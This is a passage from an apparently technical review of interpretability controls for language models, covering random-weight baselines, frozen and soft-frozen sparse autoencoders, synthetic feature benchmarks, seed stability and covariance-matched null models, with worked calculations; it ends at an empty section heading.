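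A short calculation shows how sparse structure survives random weights. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of a few directions plus noise, $a = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wa = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon,$$

which is again a sum of a few directions, with the same sparse $z$. An SAE can look for the columns of $WD$ as well as for those of $D$.

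Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random network with one hidden layer. Each 256-dimensional input combined about 5 of 512 possible directions. SAEs described these inputs much more sparsely than Gaussian inputs with the same mean and standard deviation. The difference was much smaller after both kinds of input had passed through the network, because the Gaussian data had become easier to describe sparsely. Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains the results for Pythia.

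### Token entropy

One measure did separate trained from random networks. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages on which it was most active and calculated the share $p_v$ of its total activation that fell on each token $v$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

A latent that is active only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activity equally among eight tokens has an entropy of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, which is expected if later layers respond to context and meaning rather than to particular words. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

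High entropy indicates quality only in combination with a good auto-interpretability score, since entropy was also consistently high in the control, whose latents were active on unrelated tokens. In the random networks, latents that were active on many different tokens tended to have poor scores. In the trained network, some latents had both high entropy and high scores, meaning that one description covered many different words.

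The average score can hide the difference between a random network and a trained one. Suppose 80% of a random network's latents respond to single tokens and score 0.95, while the rest are incoherent and score 0.5. In a trained network, suppose 40% respond to single tokens and also score 0.95, while 60% respond to broader themes and score 0.8. Both averages are 0.86, although only the trained network has latents that respond to themes. A better summary statistic would be the average score among latents that are active on many tokens.

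### Where training makes a difference

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had already run a version of this control on a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix, which preserves the distribution of weights exactly. Heap and colleagues cite this study as a case where auto-interpretability scores separated trained from random networks, but its appendix shows that the random network had the higher median on the main automated score, which measured how well a language model predicted a latent's activations.

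The reason was again single-token latents. The random network had more of them, and they were more strictly tied to one token. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained network scored higher than those from the random network, which scored about the same as ordinary neurons, which tend to respond to unrelated things.

The trained network also did better in two other comparisons. A human judge rated its latents as easier to interpret. And when a language model used the descriptions to predict which tokens a latent makes more likely to come next, its median accuracy was 74% for the trained network and 50%, which is chance, for the random one. The prediction test was bound to favour the trained network, because random output weights cannot promote sensible tokens. The human ratings also favoured it somewhat for this reason, because they depended partly on the same output effects.

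Results for Pythia also varied with model size. Heap and colleagues report that random networks scored relatively low at small sizes, such as 70 million parameters, and that the gap between random and trained networks narrowed as models grew.

The clearest advantage for trained networks comes from board games. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used networks trained to predict the next move from written records of chess or Othello games. Each position has known properties, such as a knight on f3, so the paper could score latents against facts instead of descriptions. "Coverage" is the F1 score of the best latent for each property, averaged over all properties. The F1 score accounts for both false alarms and misses. "Reconstruction" measures how well one can recover the whole board from latents that detect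 some property with at least 95% precision.

| Score | SAE on a random network | SAE on a trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The random network is a more realistic baseline for coverage than a score of zero, because a latent that is always active has an F1 score of 0.33 for a property that holds in 20% of positions. The trained network scores far above the random network, especially on reconstruction.

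Heap and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the data. In language, many concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words, so a network that only passes on its input already has interpretable sparse structure. A game record lists only the moves, and working out where the pieces stand after 30 moves takes computation that a random network is unlikely to perform. The scoring probably matters too, because a latent for a single move would be easy to describe but would score low on board reconstruction.

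### The dead salmon test

Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability research has produced artifacts similar to those in a 2009 MRI study, in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations and found brain regions that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested a great many locations without correcting for the number of tests. In a small example, Méloux and colleagues randomized all the weights of BERT, an older language model, fed it 300 IMDb film reviews, and averaged the activations over each review. Several principal components correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance on reviews it had not seen.

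Multiple comparisons explain part of this, as they did in the salmon study. An analyst who tests 10 components in each of 12 layers should expect about 6 correlations with $p < 0.05$ by chance. The probe's success on new reviews, however, probably reflects real information. The average activation of a random network still depends on which words the review contains, and words such as "terrible" indicate whether the review is positive or negative. It would be a mistake to attribute that information to BERT's training.

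To prevent that mistake, Méloux and colleagues propose a formal test. The analyst chooses a statistic, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network and for a number of random versions, each with its own newly trained probe. The $p$ value is calculated from the same count as in the surrogate tests for neural recordings. Méloux and colleagues list several ways to produce the random versions, including new random weights, shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. Random rotations would be useless for testing a standard linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same accuracy.

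They applied the test to three probing tasks, with 20 random networks in each.

- **Sentiment of film reviews.** Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and by much less than they had beaten a simple baseline.
- **Locations of places.** Here they used a Pythia model, asked the probe for latitude and longitude, and kept the trained embeddings in the random versions. The embeddings alone already held some geographical information, but the final layers of the trained model exceeded the random baseline.

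A test against 20 random networks is coarse because the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. A layer passes at the 5% level only if it beats all 20, since even one random network that does as well raises $p$ to 0.095. With a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, no layer could pass with fewer than 239 random networks. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing, especially since the advantage over random networks grew in the later layers.

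Méloux and colleagues themselves call removing such artifacts "a very low bar". They think a deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same network equally well, and a comparison with random weights does not show which is correct.

### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Intervening on a network might seem safer than correlating its activations with labels. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes that the network carries out a particular algorithm, then tests whether changing the network's activations has the same effect as changing the algorithm's variables. The test needs an alignment map $\varphi$, an invertible function that rearranges a layer's activations $h$ so that certain coordinates stand for each variable. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the coordinates for one variable from the second run into the first, and maps the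 result back:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_1)\ \text{with the chosen coordinates taken from}\ \varphi(h_2)\big).$$

If the network then gives the output that the algorithm would give after the same swap, the trial counts as a success. The share of successes is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Most studies require the map $\varphi$ to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. One assumption is that every layer retains all the information in the input. The map can then compute the algorithm's variables from that information, whatever the network does with it.

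Their experiments went beyond the theorem to include networks that cannot solve the task. One task was to complete a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi and ends "Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. A flexible nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on new sentences with randomly initialised Pythia models. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only when the Pythia model was fully trained. In a simpler task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, a flexible nonlinear map exceeded 80% accuracy on a random network.

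The random network shows how much of the fit comes from the map. When the map is nonlinear, nearly all of it does. The result for linear maps is more encouraging, but it depends on the assumption that networks store such variables linearly, which cannot be checked with this test.

### What random weights preserve

Every version of the control keeps the input text and the architecture. The text retains its word frequencies and the tendency of some words to occur together, and the architecture retains the path by which embeddings reach later layers. Some versions also keep the size of the weights or the trained embeddings. Every version destroys the learned relations between weights and any computation that depends on them.

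The control can therefore test whether training produced a given structure. How much to randomize depends on the claim. A test of what the later layers add to the meanings of individual words should keep the trained embeddings in the random network. If the claim is about training as a whole, the embeddings should be randomized too, because keeping them would include part of the effect in the null, which is the Narcissus effect again.

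A trained network can also score higher than a random one without any latent standing for a concept. Training changes the means and covariances of the activations, and this alone can change a measure such as explained variance. Surrogate activations with the trained network's mean and covariance remove this difference. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a further control, which randomizes parts of the SAE and leaves the network unchanged. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that randomizing the network and randomizing the SAE test for different sources of apparent interpretability.

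The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, one of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues had found insensitive to the weights, gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. When an image contains a single object, almost any method will highlight it. Likewise, when single words in a text reveal the answer, a trained network can do little better than a random one.

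Comparing a trained network with a random one cannot show whether the trained network uses a latent. Bricken and colleagues addressed that question by switching latents off and recording how the network's predictions changed. A random network is not a useful comparison here because it makes no sensible predictions in the first place. A better control is to change the trained network's activations by the same amount in another direction.

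## Sparse autoencoders with random parts and synthetic data

Heap and colleagues trained a new SAE for every network, so their comparison doesn't show how much of a score depends on training the SAE. Researchers can test this by keeping the trained network and fixing part of the SAE at random values.

### Three frozen baselines

An SAE's encoder determines which latents are active on an input, and its decoder holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Anton Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

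- a frozen decoder, whose directions keep their random starting values while the encoder trains as usual
- a frozen encoder, which keeps its random weights while the activation thresholds and the decoder train
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

They trained every version on 500 million tokens, using activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each SAE had 73,728 latents for activations with 2,304 dimensions. They repeated the comparison on a later layer and on Llama-3-8B.

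The comparison used four metrics. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality. Interpretability is the auto-interpretability score, calculated here as the share of correct guesses. Sparse probing measures how accurately a single latent identifies a concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing copies the values of selected latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the network place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

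The soft-frozen decoder baseline scored 0.79 on explained variance, compared with 0.85 for full training, 0.87 compared with 0.90 on interpretability, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing. On sparse probing, the frozen decoder baseline scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for full training. These scores are averages over three training runs on Gemma-2-2B for BatchTopK, a type of SAE that fixes the average number of active latents, here at 160.

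| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline performs close to full training on every metric, so choosing the best baseline for each metric makes the gap look smaller than it is. In one-sided tests across models, layers and SAE types, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The claim that the baselines "match" full training is therefore too strong, although several of the gaps are small given how much of the baselines' structure is fixed at random.

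The causal editing score also has a high floor, because it averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing should therefore score about 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. Measured from a floor of 0.5, the frozen decoder in the table has only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage, while the soft-frozen decoder has all of it.

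### What the free parts can learn

The frozen decoder is a poor null for interpretability and sparse probing, because both metrics depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder controls. With a trained encoder, a latent can learn to be active on city names even though the direction it adds is random. The frozen encoder is a better control for these two metrics. It did worse on both, with a one-latent probing score of 0.64 and only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability. Even this control retains some of what the network learned, because it uses a random projection of the trained network's activations.

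The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction $d$ of unit length at the limit of the constraint can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,u,$$

where $w$ is its random start and $u$ is any unit direction at right angles to $w$. Training can choose $u$ freely. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a learned component of 0.6 is 29 standard deviations from chance.

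Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has a probability below $10^{-315}$ of lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction. But a latent can be useful without pointing exactly at a feature. If five latents with unrelated starting directions all pointed partly towards the same feature and were equally active, their sum would have a cosine of 0.86 with that feature.

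Their results suggest that small movements of the decoder account for a good part of the soft-frozen baseline's success. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 still leaves room for a learned component of 0.31, and the SAE then scored 0.69 on explained variance and 0.68 on causal editing. Completely fixing the same kind of random directions lowered these scores to 0.43 and 0.56.

### Equal scores and insensitive metrics

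If a trained SAE and a restricted one score the same, the trained one may have learned nothing extra, or the metric may not capture what it learned. Korznikov and colleagues draw the second conclusion and describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of the most common suite of SAE metrics, SAEBench, supports this reading. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, and used the spread to calculate the smallest difference that a comparison of two single runs can reliably detect. For one-latent probing, this threshold was 0.035, larger than the 0.03 gap between the frozen decoder and full training. The threshold was only 0.004 for a newer version of the probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Averaging over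 three training runs helps, but the fully trained SAE's probing score had a standard deviation of 0.026 across runs. A nonsignificant difference in probing is therefore weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE architecture from three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 metrics separated the variants more clearly than chance would, and on several others the best variant was different for each seed. Two metrics that Korznikov and colleagues did not use can fall during training. Both are computed by switching off latents related to a concept and measuring how selectively this damages simple classifiers. With 500 latents switched off, both were higher for an SAE near the start of training than for the finished one.

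The amount of training data hardly affects many of the metrics either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens from three language models. Reconstruction with 50 million tokens was generally very close to reconstruction with the full run, and sparse probing results changed little even with 5 million. Interpretability sometimes got worse with more data.

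*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) obtained good probing scores without an SAE. It took a dictionary directly from the weights that Gemma 3-4B uses to turn its final activations into predictions of the next token. With one unit per concept, this dictionary reached an accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.89 for a trained SAE, and with 50 units the two were equal. The dictionary is not random, because training the language model shaped those weights, but the result shows how much of a probing score can come from the network itself.

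### Comparisons that do separate them

More demanding tests can tell trained dictionaries from random ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites one based on a sentence-completion task in which the network has to supply the right name. Trying to control the network's answer through a few latents gave different results for a frozen decoder than for trained dictionaries.

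*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared an SAE's trained encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity on matching terms between biomedical vocabularies. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher.

Testing wrong names can also make interpretability scores more informative, because a high score for a name means little if wrong names score nearly as well. *SAE-Audit* (2026) tested latents on passages written for a different latent's name. SAE latents scored only 2–4%, while random directions and ordinary neurons scored 36–66% because they are active on almost any text.

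The result of comparing dictionaries by switching latents off can depend on details that papers rarely report, although the method seems more direct. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, compared the rarest latents of a released SAE with latents from an untrained random dictionary that were active about equally often, measuring how much switching off each latent changed the network's next-token predictions. The trained latents had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones. When each effect was divided by the size of the change made to the activations, the ratio became 1.69. Both ratios differed from 1 by a statistically significant amount.

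Researchers usually switch a latent off at the token where it is most active, but Noël found that this token was the same across SAEs trained from identical starting weights for only 14% of latents in Gemma-2-2B. A fair comparison with a random dictionary therefore has to control the token as well as the size of the change. Metrics based on activity alone cannot replace measuring the effect of switching a latent off. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used linear probes to predict whether switching off a latent would raise or lower the probability of an answer, and the probes were right in only 17–35% of cases.

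### Synthetic data with known features

Researchers who generate the activations themselves can compare the features an SAE learns with the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector by adding about 20 of them with random positive coefficients. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so its number of latents and sparsity matched the data.

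When all features were equally frequent, three of the four SAE architectures explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth, TopK, keeps exactly 20 latents for every input instead of 20 on average, and it recovered 99.9%. With uneven frequencies, which are more realistic, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

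A rough calculation shows why explained variance is weak evidence here. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with a given vector. Subtracting the vector's projection onto that direction removes $0.34^2$, or 12%, of the variance. After 20 such steps, about $0.88^{20}$, or 8%, remains. A program that chose directions one at a time could therefore explain around 90% of the variance with a dictionary unrelated to the true features. An SAE's encoder would explain less because it chooses all its latents at once.

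The test also has unusually many active features for its number of dimensions, about 20 in 100. If an encoder had the true directions and measured the activation along each one, interference from the other active features would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$, where a typical active feature has size 1. About 40 inactive features would then look at least as active as a typical active one. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations between features would only make recovery harder. However, a realistic number of dimensions makes it easier.

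*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at once. By the same calculation, the interference is only 0.21, so an inactive feature would rarely look active. The test is difficult because features are correlated, their frequencies vary widely, and many belong to hierarchies. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, too few for each feature to have its own.

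No architecture recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, had the latents closest to the true features despite poor explained variance. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time as in the calculation above, reconstructed the activations better but did not learn the true features.

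Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on this benchmark and got a different ranking. With 20 active latents, TopK was best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 between true features and their nearest latents. Matryoshka was last at 0.31, and again with 100 active latents. They kept their own training settings, so a ranking on synthetic data may depend as much on tuning as on architecture. TopK's success on synthetic data did not extend to Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions remained competitive with fully trained ones.

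Synthetic data can also be used to check the metrics themselves. Chanin did this for sparse probing and the two metrics that fell during training. One of those two became negatively correlated with true quality when computing it involved switching off many latents. Interpretability and causal editing, the metrics on which the soft-frozen decoder came closest to full training, cannot be checked this way because synthetic features have no meaning to describe in words.

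### Agreement across training seeds

For real networks, where the true features are unknown, researchers can retrain the same SAE from another random seed and check which latents reappear. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) formalizes this consistency by defining an SAE as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give nearly the same directions and activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

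Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents recurred in nearly all of them, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between.

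This is evidence that full training does more than adjust random starting directions. Suppose two latents from different seeds both moved towards the same feature but each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its own, unrelated starting direction. Their learned components would give them a cosine of about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ with each other. Even if each latent had started closer to the feature than any other of the 16,384 in its SAE, the cosine would be only about 0.5. Latents that recur at 0.7 must generally have moved further than the soft-frozen baseline allows. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions stayed near their starts through the first 10% of training, by which time explained variance had almost levelled off. Much of the movement may come later, when the usual metrics hardly change.

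Ghosh and colleagues' results fit this account. They matched latents from SAEs trained on fewer tokens one to one with those of the SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a close match in both encoder and decoder rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction improved only modestly.

Recurrence also depends strongly on sparsity. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable across seeds after a billion training tokens when 64 could be active at once, and about 56% were stable when 128 could. With 256, almost none were stable, however long the SAEs were trained. Six statistics from a single run predicted which latents would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.87, so researchers may not always need to train several SAEs to find the unreliable ones.

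A latent that fails to recur across seeds may still reflect structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents individually contributed little to reconstruction and often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments, but together they occupied much the same lower-dimensional subspace in every run. If several features share a plane, different pairs of axes can describe it about equally well, and training may find a different pair with each seed.

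Similar directions do not guarantee similar effects either. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) switched off a latent in an image network, then its match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Across three combinations of network, layer and SAE width, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. In the worst case, 208 of 512 pairs failed despite cosines above 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder directions.

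None of the 3,200 pairs that matched a trained latent with one from a frozen-decoder SAE passed in any of the three settings. This control was almost bound to fail. At the layer where the change is made, Li gives the error as

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ measures how similarly the two latents are active across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activity. The smallest possible value is $1 - c^2\rho^2$, so an error of 0.25 or less requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. The closest of 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.13 with a trained one. The zero therefore confirms that the test rejects unrelated directions, but it reveals little about what the frozen SAE's encoder learned.

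## Baselines that match the mean and covariance of activations

The closest counterpart of the tensor test replaces the activations with covariance-matched surrogates, which are random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. If the surrogates show the same structure, the mean and covariance are enough to produce it. This test leaves the network and the SAE unchanged, unlike baselines that randomize the network's weights or freeze the SAE's encoder or decoder.

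### Clusters in a cloud that has none

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, applied this control to the claim that language models sort words into well-separated categories. For each token, Abrahao averaged the activations at all positions where that token came next, then grouped the averages into ten clusters with k-means. The measure of separation divides the variance within clusters by the squared distance between their centres, so a lower value means better separation.

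The usual control shuffles the cluster labels. With about 25,000 tokens, the real clusters scored 703 to 865 times better than shuffled ones, depending on the model. But Gaussian surrogates with the same covariance, clustered in the same way, scored 458 to 769 times better than their own shuffled labels. With about 500 tokens, the ratios were 20 to 31 for real activations and 12 to 25 for surrogates. Compared with the surrogates, the real clusters scored only 1.1 to 1.75 times better.

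Shuffled labels are easy to beat even when the data contain no groups. If 200 numbers are drawn from a single bell curve with variance 1, k-means with two centres splits them near the middle, into halves with means of about −0.8 and +0.8 and a variance of 0.36 each. This gives a score of $0.36/1.6^2 = 0.14$. Random labels give two groups of 100 with variance 1, whose means differ only by sampling error. The squared difference averages $2/100$, so the score is about 50, and the k-means split looks 350 times better than chance. This factor grows in proportion to the number of points per cluster, which probably explains most of the increase between 500 and 25,000 tokens.

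Abrahao calls the Gaussian null strict because real categories create variance along the lines that join them, which the surrogates reproduce. Suppose the numbers form two groups, with means of −3 and +3 and a variance of 1 each, so that they hardly overlap. Their score is $1/36$, or 0.028. The overall variance is 10, and a single bell curve with that variance still scores 0.14, because the score does not depend on scale. The two groups therefore score only 5 times lower than the matched null. This is a mild case of the Narcissus effect, so Abrahao treats the excess of 1.1 to 1.75 as a lower bound on learned structure.

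The covariance comes partly from training. Abrahao found an order of magnitude less category structure in untrained versions of the models. The Gaussian result is evidence against the claim that words fall into sharply separate groups, but it does not show that the layout of the words is accidental.

### A mean cosine that cannot vary

An earlier version of the same work reported that the ten category centres formed a simplex, a regular arrangement in which every pair of centres is at the same angle. The evidence was a mean cosine of about −0.10 between the centres after subtracting their average, close to the −0.111 of a perfect simplex. Abrahao later showed that almost any arrangement gives this value.

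Let $v_1, \dots, v_K$ be the centred vectors. They add up to zero, so

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_k v_k \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_k \lVert v_k\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} v_j\cdot v_k.$$

If all the vectors have the same length $r$, the first sum is $Kr^2$. The second sum, over $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs, must then be $-Kr^2$, which makes the mean cosine exactly $-1/(K-1)$.

Four vectors that point to the corners of a flat square have four cosines of 0 and two of −1, with a mean of −1/3. Four vectors that point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which is a simplex, have six cosines of −1/3, so the mean is the same and only the spread of the cosines distinguishes the two shapes. Random groupings of the tokens matched the ideal value at least as well as the learned categories did. This result follows from subtracting the average, so unlike the k-means result, it does not depend on the covariance.

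### Shared directions and sorted scores

Other null models preserve a simpler feature than the full covariance. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) asked whether different language models share the directions in which a change of activation most alters the next-token probabilities. Each direction changes the probability of every word, so directions from different models can be compared by their effects on each word. For models from different families, the subspaces spanned by the six leading directions overlapped by 0.698, where 1 means they coincide. Shuffling the words reduced the overlap to 0.025.

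A second null kept the size of each word's change and randomised only the directions. It gave an overlap of 0.636, which is 0.063 below the observed overlap, or about 9% of it. The null overlap is high because a small change of activation mostly affects words that were already probable, and the models largely agree on which words those are. If overlap is the average squared cosine, two random sets of six directions in $n$ dimensions overlap by $6/n$ on average. That is 0.025 for 240 words, but 0.6 if both models concentrate their changes on the same ten words.

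The excess is small but clearly above zero, with a 95% interval of 0.056 to 0.070. Picozzi's wider claim, that models agree on which contexts are alike, has better support. For each model, Picozzi measured the distance between the next-token distributions for every pair of contexts, then correlated the rankings of these distances between models. The average correlation was 0.88, against a permutation null of 0.001. At least 98% of the agreement remained after accounting for similar spelling or for the predictions of a simple model based on short word sequences. Centred kernel alignment, a popular similarity measure for activations, had a permutation null of 0.316, so a raw score of 0.35 would be little evidence of similarity.

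Sorting can also produce regularity. A language model gives every token a score, or logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. In *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026), Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri sorted these scores from highest to lowest and found that the score at rank $r$ closely follows

$$z_{(r)} \approx \mu - \alpha\log r,$$

with $R^2$ above 0.99. Sorted Gaussian random numbers fit about as well. Exponential samples gave an $R^2$ of about 0.97 and uniform ones about 0.75, so the good fit is not specific to language models, though it does depend on the distribution.

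Narashiman and colleagues therefore base their claim of learned structure on the slope $\alpha$, which is about 0.2 before training and 1.4 to 1.7 in trained models. But multiplying every logit by a constant multiplies the slope by the same constant. For the 2,000 largest of 128,000 standard normal numbers, the slope is roughly a third, so the same calculation with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 would give the slope of a trained model. Much of the change in slope could reflect a wider spread of logits, and a null with matched variance would test this. A change of scale would not explain why the models' slopes stay stable when the analysis includes more or fewer ranks.

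### Parallel directions

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) applied a test from neuroscience to language models. A model read a running record of nonsense words, left or right responses, and rewards. From time to time, the correct response to every word reversed without warning. In some sessions, the model reversed its answers to the other words too after a single error, which Zeng and Wang took as a sign that it had inferred the new context.

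They averaged the activations within each of eight conditions, which combined two contexts, two responses and two outcomes. They then paired each condition in one context with a condition in the other and computed the difference vector for each of the four pairs. Their parallelism score is the average cosine between these vectors. A score near 1 means that a change of context shifts the activations in nearly the same direction whatever the response and outcome. They tried all 24 ways of pairing the conditions and kept the highest score.

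Their null shuffles the units separately in each condition. This keeps the set of values in each condition but destroys the correspondence between units, so a direction in one condition no longer matches any direction in another. It also destroys the covariance between units, which makes the null easier to beat. The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.03 in a thousand dimensions, but 0.45 if most of the variance lies in five dimensions, as it may in real activations. Choosing the best of 24 pairings could then produce a fairly high score by chance. Surrogates with the same covariance between units would account for this.

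The main comparison is between sessions with and without inference, so it does not depend on that null. Before the model saw the next word, the parallelism score for context was about 0.70 in sessions with inference and 0.60 in the others. When Zeng and Wang fine-tuned models solely to make such difference vectors parallel, the share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 43%. This is better evidence that the geometry matters than any excess over a null.

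### One component that dominates the score

Language models often have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few units at a few token positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance on the first principal component. Variance explained then depends almost entirely on how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs that component.

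If the component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the total unexplained share $U$ splits into

$$U = w_1\,U_1 + (1-w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}},$$

where $U_1$ is the unexplained share along the component and $U_{\text{rest}}$ is the unexplained share of everything else. SAEs reconstruct the component almost perfectly, so $U$ is close to $(1-w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}}$. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, an SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the remainder unexplained.

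Massive activations also affect which latents seem important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much switching each one off harmed the model's predictions, then checked whether the top 50 recurred in SAEs trained from other seeds. The table gives the share that recurred at a cosine threshold of 0.7, the same threshold Gerasimov and colleagues used.

| Model | Variance on the first component | TopK | BatchTopK | ReLU with an activity penalty |
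|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 33% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 14% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 72.5% | 97% |

An SAE can reconstruct the dominant component with one latent aligned to it, or with several partly aligned latents whose other parts cancel. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how active they are, so it does not favour either solution, and each seed produces a different set. Switching off one latent in such a set breaks the cancellation, which makes that latent look important. A penalty on activity favours the single aligned latent, since a latent with a cosine of 0.5 to the component must be twice as active to contribute the same amount.

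Removing the component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards raised recurrence among the top 50 latents to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Recurrence across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%. Massive activations therefore explain why the most important latents failed to recur, but not why SAEs are unstable in general.

Total variance explained would be a poor summary statistic for a covariance-matched null, because the surrogates would have the same dominant component as the real activations, and an SAE would explain over 99% of their variance too.

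### Circles and lines from word counts

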